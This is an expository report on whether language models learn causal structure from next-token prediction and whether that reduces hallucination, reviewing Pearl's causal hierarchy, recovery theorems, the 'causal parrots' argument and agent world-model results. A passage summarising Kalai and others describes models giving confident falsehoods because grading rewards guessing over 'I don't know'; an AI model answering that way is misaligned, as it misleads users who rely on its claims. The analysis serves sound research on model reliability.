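# Does learning causal structure from prediction reduce hallucination in language models?

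## Prediction, causal structure and hallucination: the terms and the claim

A large language model is a neural network that calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train these networks on very large collections of writing, then use them to answer questions, write programs and summarise documents. The answers are fluent and often right, but some contain false details, such as a prize nobody won or a button that a web page does not have, stated as fluently as the rest. Researchers call these errors hallucinations.

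Many people attribute hallucination to what training leaves out. They say a network that learns only which words follow which picks up correlations and never learns what causes what. Others reply that text records a world of causes and effects, and that a network cannot predict it very well without learning something about those causes, so better prediction should mean fewer falsehoods. The two groups disagree about what a network learns from prediction, but both tend to assume that a model that knew the causes would make fewer false statements. That is a separate claim, which could be false even if networks learn as much about causes from prediction as the second group hopes.

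### Next-token prediction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Next-token prediction means training the model to assign high probability to the next token, given the tokens before it. Take a caretaker who writes one line a day in a log, noting whether people outside carry umbrellas and whether the street is wet. A typical line reads "umbrellas yes street wet". The model receives "umbrellas yes street" and spreads its probability over everything that could follow. The training program then compares this forecast with the word the caretaker actually wrote and computes a penalty, the loss:

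loss = −log₂ p(next token | tokens before it)

If the model gives "wet" a probability of 50%, the loss is 1 bit. At 83%, it falls to about 0.27 bits. The program averages the loss over all positions in the training text and adjusts the network's parameters, step by step, to lower that average. The loss on a word is also the number of bits an ideal code would need to store it, which is why some researchers describe prediction as compression.

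Suppose the street is wet on 83% of the days with umbrellas. A model that assigns 83% to "wet" has an average loss of 0.66 bits at this position. A model that assigns 50% has an average loss of 1 bit, and a model that assigns 99% has an average loss of about 1.1 bits, because its loss is more than six bits each time the rare "dry" occurs. The loss is therefore lowest when the model assigns the true frequencies, and both overconfidence and ignorance raise it. The formula has no term for why umbrellas and wet streets occur together.

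### Structural causal models and Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard mathematics for that "why". Its central object is the structural causal model (SCM): a set of variables and, for each one, a function that computes its value from its direct causes and an independent noise term. Three lines suffice for the caretaker's street:

- Rain falls on 30% of days, by chance.
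- People carry umbrellas if it rains, and also on one dry day in ten, when the forecast was wrong.
- The street is wet if it rains, and also on one dry day in ten, when a cleaning lorry has passed.

Rain, which the caretaker never records, is a confounder here. It is a common cause of umbrellas and wet streets, so the two correlate even though neither causes the other.

Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels. The first, association, covers how observing one thing changes the probability of another. For example, when umbrellas are out, the probability that the street is wet is 83%. We can calculate this from the three lines, or get the same answer by counting entries in the log alone. Such a log is observational data, a record of a system that nobody has interfered with.

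An intervention sets a variable from outside. For example, the town council might hand every passer-by an umbrella, which Pearl writes as do(umbrellas = yes). To compute the result, we replace the line that normally determines umbrellas with the fixed value and leave the other lines unchanged. The probability that the street is wet stays at its usual 37%, because handing out umbrellas does not cause rain. Data collected after an intervention are called interventional data.

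A counterfactual states what would have happened in a given case if one variable had been different. Suppose that yesterday people carried umbrellas and the street was wet. To work out whether the street would still have been wet if they had all left their umbrellas at home, we keep yesterday's circumstances, whatever they were, change only the umbrellas and recompute. Umbrellas do not appear in the line for the street, so it would certainly still have been wet.

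The same two variables thus give 83%, 37% and 100%. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Pearl called the levels "What is?", "What if?" and "Why?". A theorem shows that answers at one level do not in general determine the answers at the level above.

The example also shows how causal ignorance could lead a model to make a false statement. If a model trained only on the log is given the opening "the council handed out umbrellas, so the street is", it may well assign a probability of 83% to "wet". It has then relied on a spurious correlation, a statistical association in the training data that does not reflect a causal link between the two things. People who blame hallucination on missing causal knowledge have this type of error in mind.

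### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers in translation, summarisation and question answering have used "hallucination" to mean different things. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering would call it true.

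Their scheme resolves the dispute by making four choices explicit:

- The reference world contains what is true for the purpose at hand. Formally it is a set of possible states, a set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and the rules that say which combinations may occur.
- The view is the part of that world relevant to the input, and in practice the part that the model gets to see.
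- The conflict policy settles which source wins when two disagree.
- The truth function takes each separate claim in the output and returns true, false or unknown.

An output contains a hallucination if the truth function returns "false" for at least one of its claims. The summariser uses the passage as the reference world and lets it override everything else, so "has no real address" counts as false. The question-answering researcher uses the actual world and lets outside facts override the passage, so the same words count as true, even though the model saw the same text and produced the same sentence. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless we know which reference world the judges used.

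When the reference world doesn't settle whether an invented claim is true, the claim has the value "unknown" and doesn't count as a hallucination under the definition. Liu and colleagues discuss a model that describes Freedonia, a country invented for a Marx Brothers film, even though a retrieved document describes the place as fictional, with no capital. The model names a capital, which is false. It also gives the country two million inhabitants, but that claim is unknown because nothing in the reference world fixes Freedonia's population.

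The scheme also distinguishes hallucination from bad decisions. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a software agent has to click the "Submit" button on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent says it will click "Submit", it hallucinates, because it has claimed that a button exists when it doesn't. If it describes both buttons correctly but then clicks "Cancel", all its claims are true but its action is wrong, which Liu and colleagues call a planning error.

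### The risk of circularity

The same paper, subtitled *It's The World Model, Stupid!*, defines hallucination in its abstract as inaccurate internal world modelling that becomes visible to the user. A world model here is an internal representation of the states and rules of the domain that produced the data, which the model uses to produce its output. Under this definition of hallucination, the claim that better world models reduce hallucination adds very little, because much of it is already contained in the definition.

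The paper's formal definition of hallucination is better than its slogan. It refers only to claims in the output and a reference world outside the model, not to the model's internal workings. The surrounding prose is inconsistent. Liu and colleagues first limit the word to mistaken beliefs, excluding cases in which a model "may know it is uncertain" but answers confidently because it was trained to. Later they accept that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world can hallucinate by making overconfident statements. This report uses the formal definition, which fits the later usage but not the earlier one. A hallucination is an output containing a claim that is false in the reference world, whatever the reason.

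How a model's inner structure relates to its false statements is an empirical question, provided that researchers measure the two separately. In chess, for instance, they can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as the position of the pieces from the network's internal activations. They can then ask the model questions about the same game and count the false answers. Liu and colleagues describe two ways the measurements could differ. A model may represent the board well but make false claims because it is overconfident, or it may represent the board poorly but avoid false claims by abstaining, or declining to answer. Researchers would not be measuring the two separately if they tested causal knowledge by asking causal questions and then counted the same wrong answers as hallucinations.

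A model can also avoid hallucinating by abstaining. An agent that fails to register the payment button and admits that it does not know how to proceed makes no false claim, but it also does not pay the bill. Evaluations should therefore report the share of correct answers alongside the hallucination rate, so that readers do not mistake abstention for knowledge.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and distinguishes models that learn regularities by passive observation from models that predict how an environment responds to an action. The caretaker's log could teach a passive model that umbrellas accompany wet streets, but only a model that correctly predicts the effect of the council's free umbrellas has learned the street's causal structure. Evidence that a network tracks the state of its domain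 is therefore weaker than evidence that it has learned how interventions would change that domain.

### Two links and two kinds of fact

The claim that learning causal structure from prediction reduces hallucination depends on two links. The learning link is that models learn causal structure from next-token prediction. The error link is that a model with more causal structure makes fewer false statements. Either can hold without the other, since a model might learn causal structure from prediction but still hallucinate for an unrelated reason, or might learn none from prediction but become more truthful after acquiring causal knowledge another way. An experiment that finds a representation of a chessboard inside a network therefore supports the learning link at most. A fall in the hallucination rate after a change in training supports the error link only if the change worked by giving the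 model more causal structure.

The error link also depends on what the false statement is about. A structure-determined fact, such as whether a chess move is legal, follows from the rules of a domain and its present state. Liu and colleagues describe a position in which a pawn blocks White's path to the black queen. A model that knows the rules and the board can work out that White cannot capture the queen, even if no one has written about that position. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, follows from no rule or pattern, so a model cannot work it out from an understanding of the domain.

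Structural causal models contain the same division. Some facts follow from the functions and the known causes. For example, if it rained on 3 March, the street was wet. Whether the cleaning lorry came on a particular dry day depends on the noise term, and a person who knows every equation of the street still has to look it up. Many questions involve both kinds of fact. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an imaginary model gives the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature as Haruki Murakami, when it was Jon Fosse. Knowing how the prize works narrows the field to living writers of some standing, but isn't enough to identify Fosse.

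The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a related distinction in a half-joking essay of April 2025 on why people fail. According to a summary on the Korean blog startedstar, he attributes some failures to faulty perception or memory and others to a faulty model of cause and effect. Misremembering a birthday is a failure of memory, so improving the causal model would not correct it.

### What Sutskever, Pearl and LeCun hold

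Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its longtime chief scientist, has made the best-known case for the learning link. In a conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang in March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release, he argues that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that compresses the correlations in text well enough ends up representing the process that produced them (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). His example is predicting the culprit's name when the detective announces it on the last page of a novel. A reader who has followed the clues can do this, while one who knows only which names are common in novels will mostly fail. In *Ilya Sutskever*, he tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it.

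In HackerNoon's *An Interview with Ilya Sutskever, Co-Founder of OpenAI*, the journalist Craig Smith told Sutskever that ChatGPT had credited Smith with awards he never won. Sutskever answered that trained models "already know everything they need to know about the underlying reality", and that the trouble lay in their outputs. He proposed further training in which people rate the model's answers, and he saw a high chance that this would deal with hallucination completely. So the most prominent defender of the claim that prediction teaches models causal structure did not argue that learning this structure reduces hallucination. His example of a detective novel also differs from Smith's case, because the clues in a good detective novel determine the culprit, but nothing in the processes behind language determines which awards one journalist has won.

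The forecast was too hopeful, because three years later Liu and colleagues still describe hallucination as a persistent problem in the leading models. In Patel's second interview, also titled *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, Sutskever still describes training text as the world projected by people onto text, but he now holds that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He says a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows far less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that the models make. He wonders whether a model might make a given error because something happened to have less support in the training data. He does not withdraw the learning link, but his remarks suggest that what the models learn is patchier than he thought in 2023.

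A 2025 paper by Kalai and others gives an account of hallucination similar to his but more developed. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that some errors are unavoidable in training on text, because the data do not match the facts perfectly, networks have limited capacity and some problems are too hard to compute. These errors persist as confident falsehoods because later training and testing mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On this view, a model can be ignorant without hallucinating, and the way to prevent hallucination is to change the marking. Liu and colleagues accept that this would suppress false claims, but object that the agent with no idea of the payment button would still fail at its task.

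In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie placed machine learning on the level of association and argued that no amount of observational data could lift it to the levels above. When Mackenzie asked him in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023) whether that had changed, Pearl said it had, because he had overlooked that the training text might itself contain causal information. People who have tried things out write down what happened, and a program can repeat what they wrote. If the caretaker wrote in the log that the council once gave away umbrellas and the street stayed dry, the log contains a record of an intervention as well as passive observations. Zhu similarly argues that text is full of actions and their consequences, so training a model to predict the next word sometimes amounts to training it to predict the result of an action.

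Despite this concession, Pearl maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He had given it the firing-squad puzzle from his book, in which two riflemen shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal, and asked what would have happened had one of them held his fire. ChatGPT first digressed about the dangers of shooting people, but after some prompting it answered correctly that the other rifleman's shot would still have killed the prisoner. Pearl predicted that a problem of the same form about inoculations would require prompting from scratch. He rated reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and receives rewards, slightly higher, at "level one and three-fourths", because such a program learns the effects of moves it has tried but cannot work out the effect of an untried move, or of two combined. Pearl therefore disputes that borrowed causal sentences amount to causal structure.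 The interview does not discuss hallucination.

His more recent position is available only second-hand. According to a February 2026 social-media post, reproduced in the blog entry *Scaling won't get you to AGI* (2026), he argues that language models face mathematical limits that greater size will not remove. The models never receive hospitals' raw data on treatments, only doctors' written interpretations. This fits the view in the 2023 interview that the text contains real causal knowledge, but that other people inferred it.

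In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs AMI Labs, supports training systems through prediction, though he is often described as an opponent of it. He spent more than a decade training systems to predict video, hoping this would teach them how the world works, and he still regards that hope as the whole idea behind this type of learning. He objects to predicting every detail of the raw input. He wants systems to learn an abstract representation that leaves out what nobody could predict, and to make their predictions within that representation. They should also learn what follows from an action, and he describes a world model of this kind as a causal model: "state, action, next state". Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports him as adding that real reasoning includes running counterfactuals,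 which is Pearl's third level, whereas a language model just produces a token.

LeCun has offered two largely unrelated explanations for false answers. In the conversation with Manyika, he says that developers correct models on common questions, that the supply of uncommon ones is endless, and that on those "you get nonsense". This comes close to the error link, since a model that had learned real causal structure could work out answers it had not been trained to give. The other explanation concerns how models generate text. According to vessenes, in *Ask HN*, a question on the forum Hacker News, LeCun believes that language models will always hallucinate because small errors in choosing tokens compound. AI Scroll's *The Man Who Raised $1 Billion* gives a formula for this. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is 37% for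 a hundred tokens when e is 1%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that later tokens cannot repair earlier ones, and both assumptions are open to doubt. It also leaves out causal knowledge, so it would apply even to a model with flawless causal knowledge if that model still made occasional errors in choosing tokens.

LeCun remained as critical in April 2026, when he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", as Brown University (2026) reported. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he granted that next-token prediction works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language. He argued that the next advance will come from systems that learn physical laws and causal relations, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's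 *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

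## When prediction can and cannot reveal causes

A network can predict observational data as well as possible without its predictions determining what causes what. Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved this in the causal hierarchy theorem. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) explains the theorem using an oracle, an imaginary source that correctly answers every question of a given kind. An oracle for questions about association almost always gives too little information to answer all questions about intervention. Here "almost always" means that a system with randomly drawn mechanisms has zero probability of being an exception.

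### Three wirings, one table

Imagine a machine with two lights, X and Y. Each is on half the time, and they agree on 90% of occasions. At least three wirings would produce this pattern:

- Forward: X comes on at random half the time. Y copies X but gets it wrong one time in ten.
- Backward: Y comes on at random half the time. X copies Y but gets it wrong one time in ten.
- Hidden: a concealed switch is on half the time. X copies the switch exactly, and Y copies it but gets it wrong one time in ten.

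Under every wiring, both lights are on 45% of the time, both are off 45% of the time, only X is on 5% of the time and only Y is on 5% of the time. An engineer who logs the lights, X first, therefore gets statistically identical logs from all three machines. The best possible predictor has an average loss of 1 bit on X and 0.47 bits on Y for all three. A bigger network or a longer log would give a better estimate of the four percentages, but the percentages are the same under every wiring, so no amount of training on the log can show which wiring produced it.

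The differences appear when the engineer forces a light on:

| Wiring | P(Y on), X seen on | P(Y on), do(X on) | P(X on), do(Y on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Backward | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hidden | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model trained on this log predicts Y from X because the engineer listed X first. If the log listed Y first, the model would predict X from Y with the same total loss, so the order of prediction doesn't show which variable causes the other.

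### Assumptions that narrow the choice

The theorem applies when we assume nothing about the system beyond the data. For sequences, the most useful extra assumption is time order. If X always lights up before Y, then Y cannot cause X, and we can discard the backward wiring. Time order rules out more graphs as the number of variables grows. Four variables can form 543 causal graphs without loops, but only 64 fit a given order. Time order does not rule out the hidden wiring, because a concealed switch could light X first and Y a moment later.

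Data from varied conditions can also reveal the direction of causation. Suppose a second machine differs from the first only in that X is on 80% of the time. Under the forward wiring, Y is still on in 90% of the cases where X is on, but the share of cases with X on among those where Y is on rises from 90% to 97%. The frequency of the effect given the cause stays the same, so an analyst who compares the logs can infer the direction, provided that only the cause's own frequency changed. The analyst must also assume that there is no hidden switch, because a hidden switch that was on 80% of the time in the second machine would produce the same two logs as the forward wiring.

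The shape of the noise sometimes reveals the direction of cause too. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of altitude and temperature readings from many places. If temperature depends linearly on altitude, and the noise around the line does not follow a bell curve, a standard algorithm can infer from the readings alone that altitude causes temperature. The algorithm works because the noise is independent of altitude, whereas if we predicted altitude from temperature, the errors would depend on temperature.

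If researchers already know the causal diagram, a sequence predictor can compute interventional probabilities. *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines* presents a method that converts data from such a diagram into sequences of tokens, so that a network trained on them can compute these probabilities directly.

### What a near-perfect sequence predictor reveals

Several papers from 2026 use time order to prove that a good enough predictor contains the causal graph. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, consider several quantities measured at regular intervals, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that predicts the next values from a window of past ones. They require four conditions, plus some smoothness:

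- Unobserved influences create no dependence between a variable and things that do not cause it. In the simplest case, there are no hidden common causes.
- Every cause acts with a delay of at least one step.
- The window reaches back far enough to include every cause.
- No effects cancel exactly, which would leave a real cause without any statistical trace. Researchers call this condition faithfulness.

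Under these conditions, the value of variable j at ℓ steps in the past is a direct cause of variable i now exactly when

E[(∂ log p(xᵢ,ₜ | past) / ∂xⱼ,ₜ₋ℓ)²] > 0

Variable j is a cause of i if slightly changing j's past value, while holding the rest of the past fixed, changes the predicted distribution of i. The proof relies on two conditions: we know the whole relevant past, and nothing hidden connects the variables. Under these conditions, only direct causes still carry information about what comes next.

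Wang and colleagues note that their theorem holds for any model that fits the conditional distribution, not just the transformers named in the title, so the causal content comes from the four conditions rather than the network. In simulations, they recovered graphs about as well as established algorithms or better, and accuracy rose with the amount and variety of data. They name hidden variables and effects within a single time step as limitations.

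*TRACE* (Math and Lienhart, 2026) uses discrete events, which are more like tokens, such as the fault codes in a car's log. It takes a trained predictor and computes how much an earlier event changes the forecast of a later one, given the history before the earlier event. To test for a delayed effect, it fills the steps in between with random events, so that the earlier event cannot act through them. If the change exceeds a threshold, it draws an arrow from the earlier event to the later one. Besides time order, the method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that the predictor's probabilities are within a small distance ε of the true ones, and that every real effect is large enough to distinguish from the predictor's error.

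On simulated sequences with 1,000 event types, the method had an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative. F1 accounts for both missed and false arrows and equals 1 for a perfect graph. Poorer predictors mostly missed arrows and rarely added false ones. The later conference version, *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph* (Math and Lienhart), adds a proof that lowering the ordinary training loss also lowers an upper bound on the error in the graph. *seq2cause* (2026) extends the same test from events that cause other events to events that cause an outcome.

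The theorem in the February version of *TRACE* guarantees much less than the simulations suggest. If ε is 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the formula for the predictor's contribution to the error gives about 0.62 nats. The theorem requires every real effect to carry more than twice that, or about 1.24 nats, but information about a yes-or-no event cannot exceed 0.69 nats. At that accuracy, the theorem therefore covers no system with any causal arrows, and it starts to cover some only when ε falls below about 0.002 nats. The success in simulation is more an experimental finding than a consequence of the proof.

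Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026), in *Models with a Cause*, study the causal structure of token sequences themselves, meaning how each token depends on earlier ones. They prove that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model when the sequences are ordered in time and satisfy the standard causal assumptions. They then trained transformers on artificial sequences in which each token depended on the previous one according to one of several sets of probabilities. The transformers learned which tokens are independent of each other, given the rest, by ranking probabilities correctly without matching their exact values. This suggests that a predictor can be useful without being near-perfect, at least for simple sequences.

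Researchers can easily mistake a good fit for a causal discovery. In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) began with a small network trained only on next-step prediction, whose weights seemed to reveal the causal graph. A plain linear model did as well or better. On Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with a known graph, the network scored 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while an established causal method scored 0.99. Interventional data had seemed to help the network especially, but about 60% of that advantage came from having more data, and the rest disappeared when the researchers used standard do(X = c) interventions.

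The failure does not refute the theorems, because Lade and colleagues read the graph directly from the weights, whereas Wang and colleagues and Math and Lienhart examine how the predictions respond to the input. The network also predicted poorly, with a larger error than the best tuned linear model in all 48 settings of one comparison, so it was not the kind of predictor that the theorems assume. Still, the study shows that training on prediction does not by itself make every part of a network a causal graph.

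Ordinary text violates the condition on hidden common causes because the world it describes is a common cause of the words in it. The caretaker's log never mentions rain, so all these methods would draw an arrow from the umbrella entry to the street entry. That arrow is wrong even as a claim about the log, because changing the umbrella entry would not have changed what the caretaker saw and wrote about the street. If the caretaker had recorded rain first, the umbrella entry would add no information about the street, and the methods would not draw the arrow. Text that mentions the relevant causes therefore comes closer to meeting the condition.

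### Text that reports experiments

Training text can also offer a more direct way round the theorem, as Pearl conceded in 2023. A language model receives the text passively, but the text can report interventions, so it is not purely observational. The engineer may have forced X on a thousand times and written down what Y did. After the words "we forced X on, and Y was", the next word is "on" 90% of the time under the forward wiring and 50% of the time under the other two wirings. If the true figure is 50%, a predictor that carries over its 90% from the ordinary log has an average loss of 1.74 bits on that word, against 1 bit for a predictor that gives 50%, so ordinary training now penalises confusing observation with intervention.

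This route works only if somebody did the experiment and reported it truthfully, the wording distinguishes "we forced X on" from "X was on", and the training text contains enough such reports. Even then, the reports cover only the systems that people have tested. The model has to generalise to answer questions about other systems, and critics doubt that it can.

### The causal-parrots argument

Zečević and colleagues call the presence of causal facts in training text a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem. They accept that it lets language models answer causal questions, but deny that this makes the models causal. Their argument has four steps:

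1. Observational data do not determine causal facts unless we add causal assumptions.
2. Text can supply causal facts, because people write them down.
3. When a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the answer was in its training data and was the best answer for reducing the training error.
4. Reciting a causal fact is different from understanding it, so the model is a "causal parrot".

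They make the second step precise with a meta-SCM, an SCM whose observational data can answer interventional questions about another SCM. Their example uses a real correlation between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates, which wealth could explain. In a simplified version with fair coin tosses for the unobserved influences, 25% of all countries have many laureates, compared with 50% of countries that eat a lot of chocolate. If we forced a country to eat more chocolate, its chance of having many laureates would stay at 25%. The meta-SCM has a single variable, a drawing of the causal graph with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates. Anyone who sees the drawing can tell that chocolate has no effect on laureates and that the answer is therefore 25%. An encyclopaedia article can provide the same information as the drawing.

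The first step is a theorem, and the example establishes the second. The argument depends most on the third, which Zečević and colleagues present as a conjecture. They say that proving it would require identifying the meta-SCM that generated the causal facts in the training data, showing that those facts are the best answers for reducing the training error, and showing that models give those answers. They call the first two tasks "arguably infeasible or at least fiendishly difficult to validate", and their experiments address only the last.

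Those experiments used models now several generations old. One test had 20 questions like "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten letters. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Zečević and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have seen earlier versions of the letter-chain questions in training, though they call this speculation.

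The conjecture is hard to refute from the behaviour of a model trained on the web. Wrong answers fit the view that models lack causal understanding, and right answers can always be attributed to the training text, which nobody can search for every possible source. The conjecture is also ambiguous. If it means that the particular answer must have appeared in the training data, then correct answers about Quabs and Blaongs are evidence against it, since presumably nobody had written about them. If it also allows a model to apply a general pattern, such as "causes of causes are causes", to new cases, it is more plausible but no longer supports the conclusion that models lack causal understanding, because applying such patterns to new cases is a large part of what people mean by causal reasoning.

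The fourth step also conflicts with the paper's earlier definition, under which a model is causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer. Zečević and colleagues add that "it does not matter where" the fact comes from. Under that definition, a model that only recites facts is causal with respect to every such question it answers correctly. Their conclusion depends on a stricter standard, which associates understanding with learning from physical measurements.

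Researchers can test the strict version of the conjecture by writing the training data themselves, leaving out every answer to certain causal questions, and then asking the trained model those questions. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) did this with counterfactuals in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*.

### Agents that cope with change

Other theorems show what a system must have learned, given what it can do. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that sees part of its environment and makes one decision, such as a diagnosis. Local interventions then change the environment. Each one alters a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as forcing a light on or switching it to the opposite state. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. Its regret is the difference between its average result and the best possible average.

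Suppose a ticket costs 70p and pays £1 if light Y is on, and the engineer has just forced light X on. Under the forward wiring the ticket is worth 90p, so the agent should buy it. Under the backward and hidden wirings it is worth 50p, so the agent should refuse. An agent that relies on the ordinary log will buy in all three cases, losing an average of 20p in each of the last two. If an agent always decides correctly, an observer can work out from its decisions what forcing X does, and could find the exact probability by varying the price. Richens and Everitt instead keep the payoffs fixed, vary the mixture of interventions, and calculate the probabilities from the mixtures at which the best decision changes.

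"Robust agents learn causal world models" proves that, in almost all environments of this kind, an agent's best decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the full causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the payoff, including variables the agent never sees. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best ones, the recovered model is approximately right, with an error proportional to the shortfall, or regret, although weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment can keep making good decisions only with a good approximation of how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

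The theorem covers tasks in which the agent's decision does not change the part of the environment that determines the payoff, and it requires low regret across a very large set of interventions. "Learned" means that the causal information can be recovered from the agent's decisions, not that the agent contains a causal graph. Most importantly, the theorem shows that an agent this robust has learned a causal model, but not that training on prediction produces such robustness. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. An agent trained only on the engineer's log is therefore not guaranteed to bet well once someone starts forcing lights on.

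Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act repeatedly and pursue goals with several steps. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and each action leads to a new state with a fixed probability P. They recover P by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals: after n tries of an action, a certain result must have occurred at most k times, or more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it treats as easier, and by varying k they can estimate P. For an agent that handles goals of up to n steps and falls short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction δ, the error is at most

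√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11. With 201 steps, it falls to about 0.05. The paper also proves that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that pursues only immediate results, because such an agent can be optimal without any world model.

This world model predicts what follows from each action, but it need not contain the causal graph. Richens and colleagues explain the gap with two variables that change at the same time. Suppose the lights take new values every minute and none of the agent's actions affects only one of them. The three wirings then give the same probabilities for the next state, so an agent can plan equally well without knowing which is correct. If the agent has a button that forces X on, the probabilities after pressing it are 90% or 50%, depending on the wiring, and the model must include that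 difference. These agents need to know the effects of the actions available to them, while the agents that Richens and Everitt describe must also cope when someone else changes any part of the environment.

Two extensions from 2026 relax the assumptions. The first, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), requires low regret only on average and allows agents that act partly at random. The effects of actions are still recoverable, but counterfactuals and causal links between simultaneous variables are not. The forward wiring shows why counterfactuals are not recoverable. Suppose X and Y are both on, and we ask whether Y would have been on if X had been off. If an error means that Y shows the opposite of X, then no error occurred, and Y would have been off. But suppose instead that one machine in ten has a Y light that is stuck on, one in ten has a Y light that is stuck off, and the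 rest copy X perfectly. Forcing X on or off across many machines gives the same percentages as in the first case, but there is a one-in-nine chance that Y would have been on anyway.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment's state. The goals still refer to the true state, so an agent may reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. The result no longer holds if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent can meet all such goals while knowing nothing about the states.

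### Which premises a language model meets

| Premise | Results that need it | Does a language model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causes come earlier in the sequence than effects | Wang and colleagues; Math and Lienhart; Rushing and Gomez-Lavin | Yes for tokens, but often not for the events described: "the street was wet because it had rained" |
| No misleading hidden common causes | Wang and colleagues; Math and Lienhart | No, except where the text itself mentions the relevant causes |
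| Near-perfect prediction | Math and Lienhart | Unknown, because nobody knows the true probabilities of text |
| Truthful reports of interventions | The route through text that reports experiments | Partly: there are many for common medicines and almost none for one caretaker's street |
| Low regret under all local interventions | Richens and Everitt | Next-token training does not require it |
| Success at goals with many steps | Richens and colleagues; Cifuentes | Next-token training does not require it, but later training on tasks may |

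Developers often train language models further on tasks such as repairing software, in which the model runs a program, reads the error message and tries again. A model that succeeds at long tasks of this type is much closer to the agents in the theorems, which gives some reason to expect that it has learned what its actions do. But that knowledge would come from acting as well as from predicting text, and it would cover software better than medicine or history. The limitation that Cifuentes describes may also apply, because the model sees only text and its success is often judged by text.

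The best argument that next-token training alone can reveal causes is that text covers so many situations, including reported experiments, that a low loss requires good predictions under many kinds of change. Richens and Everitt similarly speculate that training across many domains gives a system an incentive to learn a causal model. But the loss is an average, so rare cases hardly affect it. If one line in 10,000 of the engineer's log reports that someone forced X on, treating X as merely observed to be on in those lines adds less than 0.0001 bits per line to a model's average loss. The model can come very close to the lowest possible loss and still be wrong about every intervention. Nayebi likewise argues that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test.

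## Which hallucinations causal knowledge could remove in principle

A language model with a complete and correct causal model of its domain, whether learned from prediction or acquired another way, might still make false statements. The claim that causal knowledge reduces hallucination therefore needs its own argument. Coppola (2024), in *Logical Discrete Graphical Models Must Supplement Large Language Models for Information Synthesis*, defends the strongest form of this claim: "a model which is both sensible and aware of causality cannot hallucinate".

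### The argument that causal awareness rules out hallucination

Coppola argues that a model never makes anything up if it can explain why it gives each answer and its way of explaining is sensible, because it can then always state the basis for its beliefs. The proposed system is a network of propositions joined by "and" and "or". A rule might link "x likes y and y likes x" to "x and y are dating", with a learned weight that turns the link into a probability. To conclude that Jack is dating Jill, the system has to go through the propositions that Jack likes Jill and that Jill likes Jack, so every answer comes with its explanation.

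"Causality" here means the reasons for an answer, which can differ from the causes of an event. Umbrellas in the street are a good reason to believe the street is wet, but they don't make it wet. A model could therefore satisfy the first premise without any causal structure in Pearl's sense.

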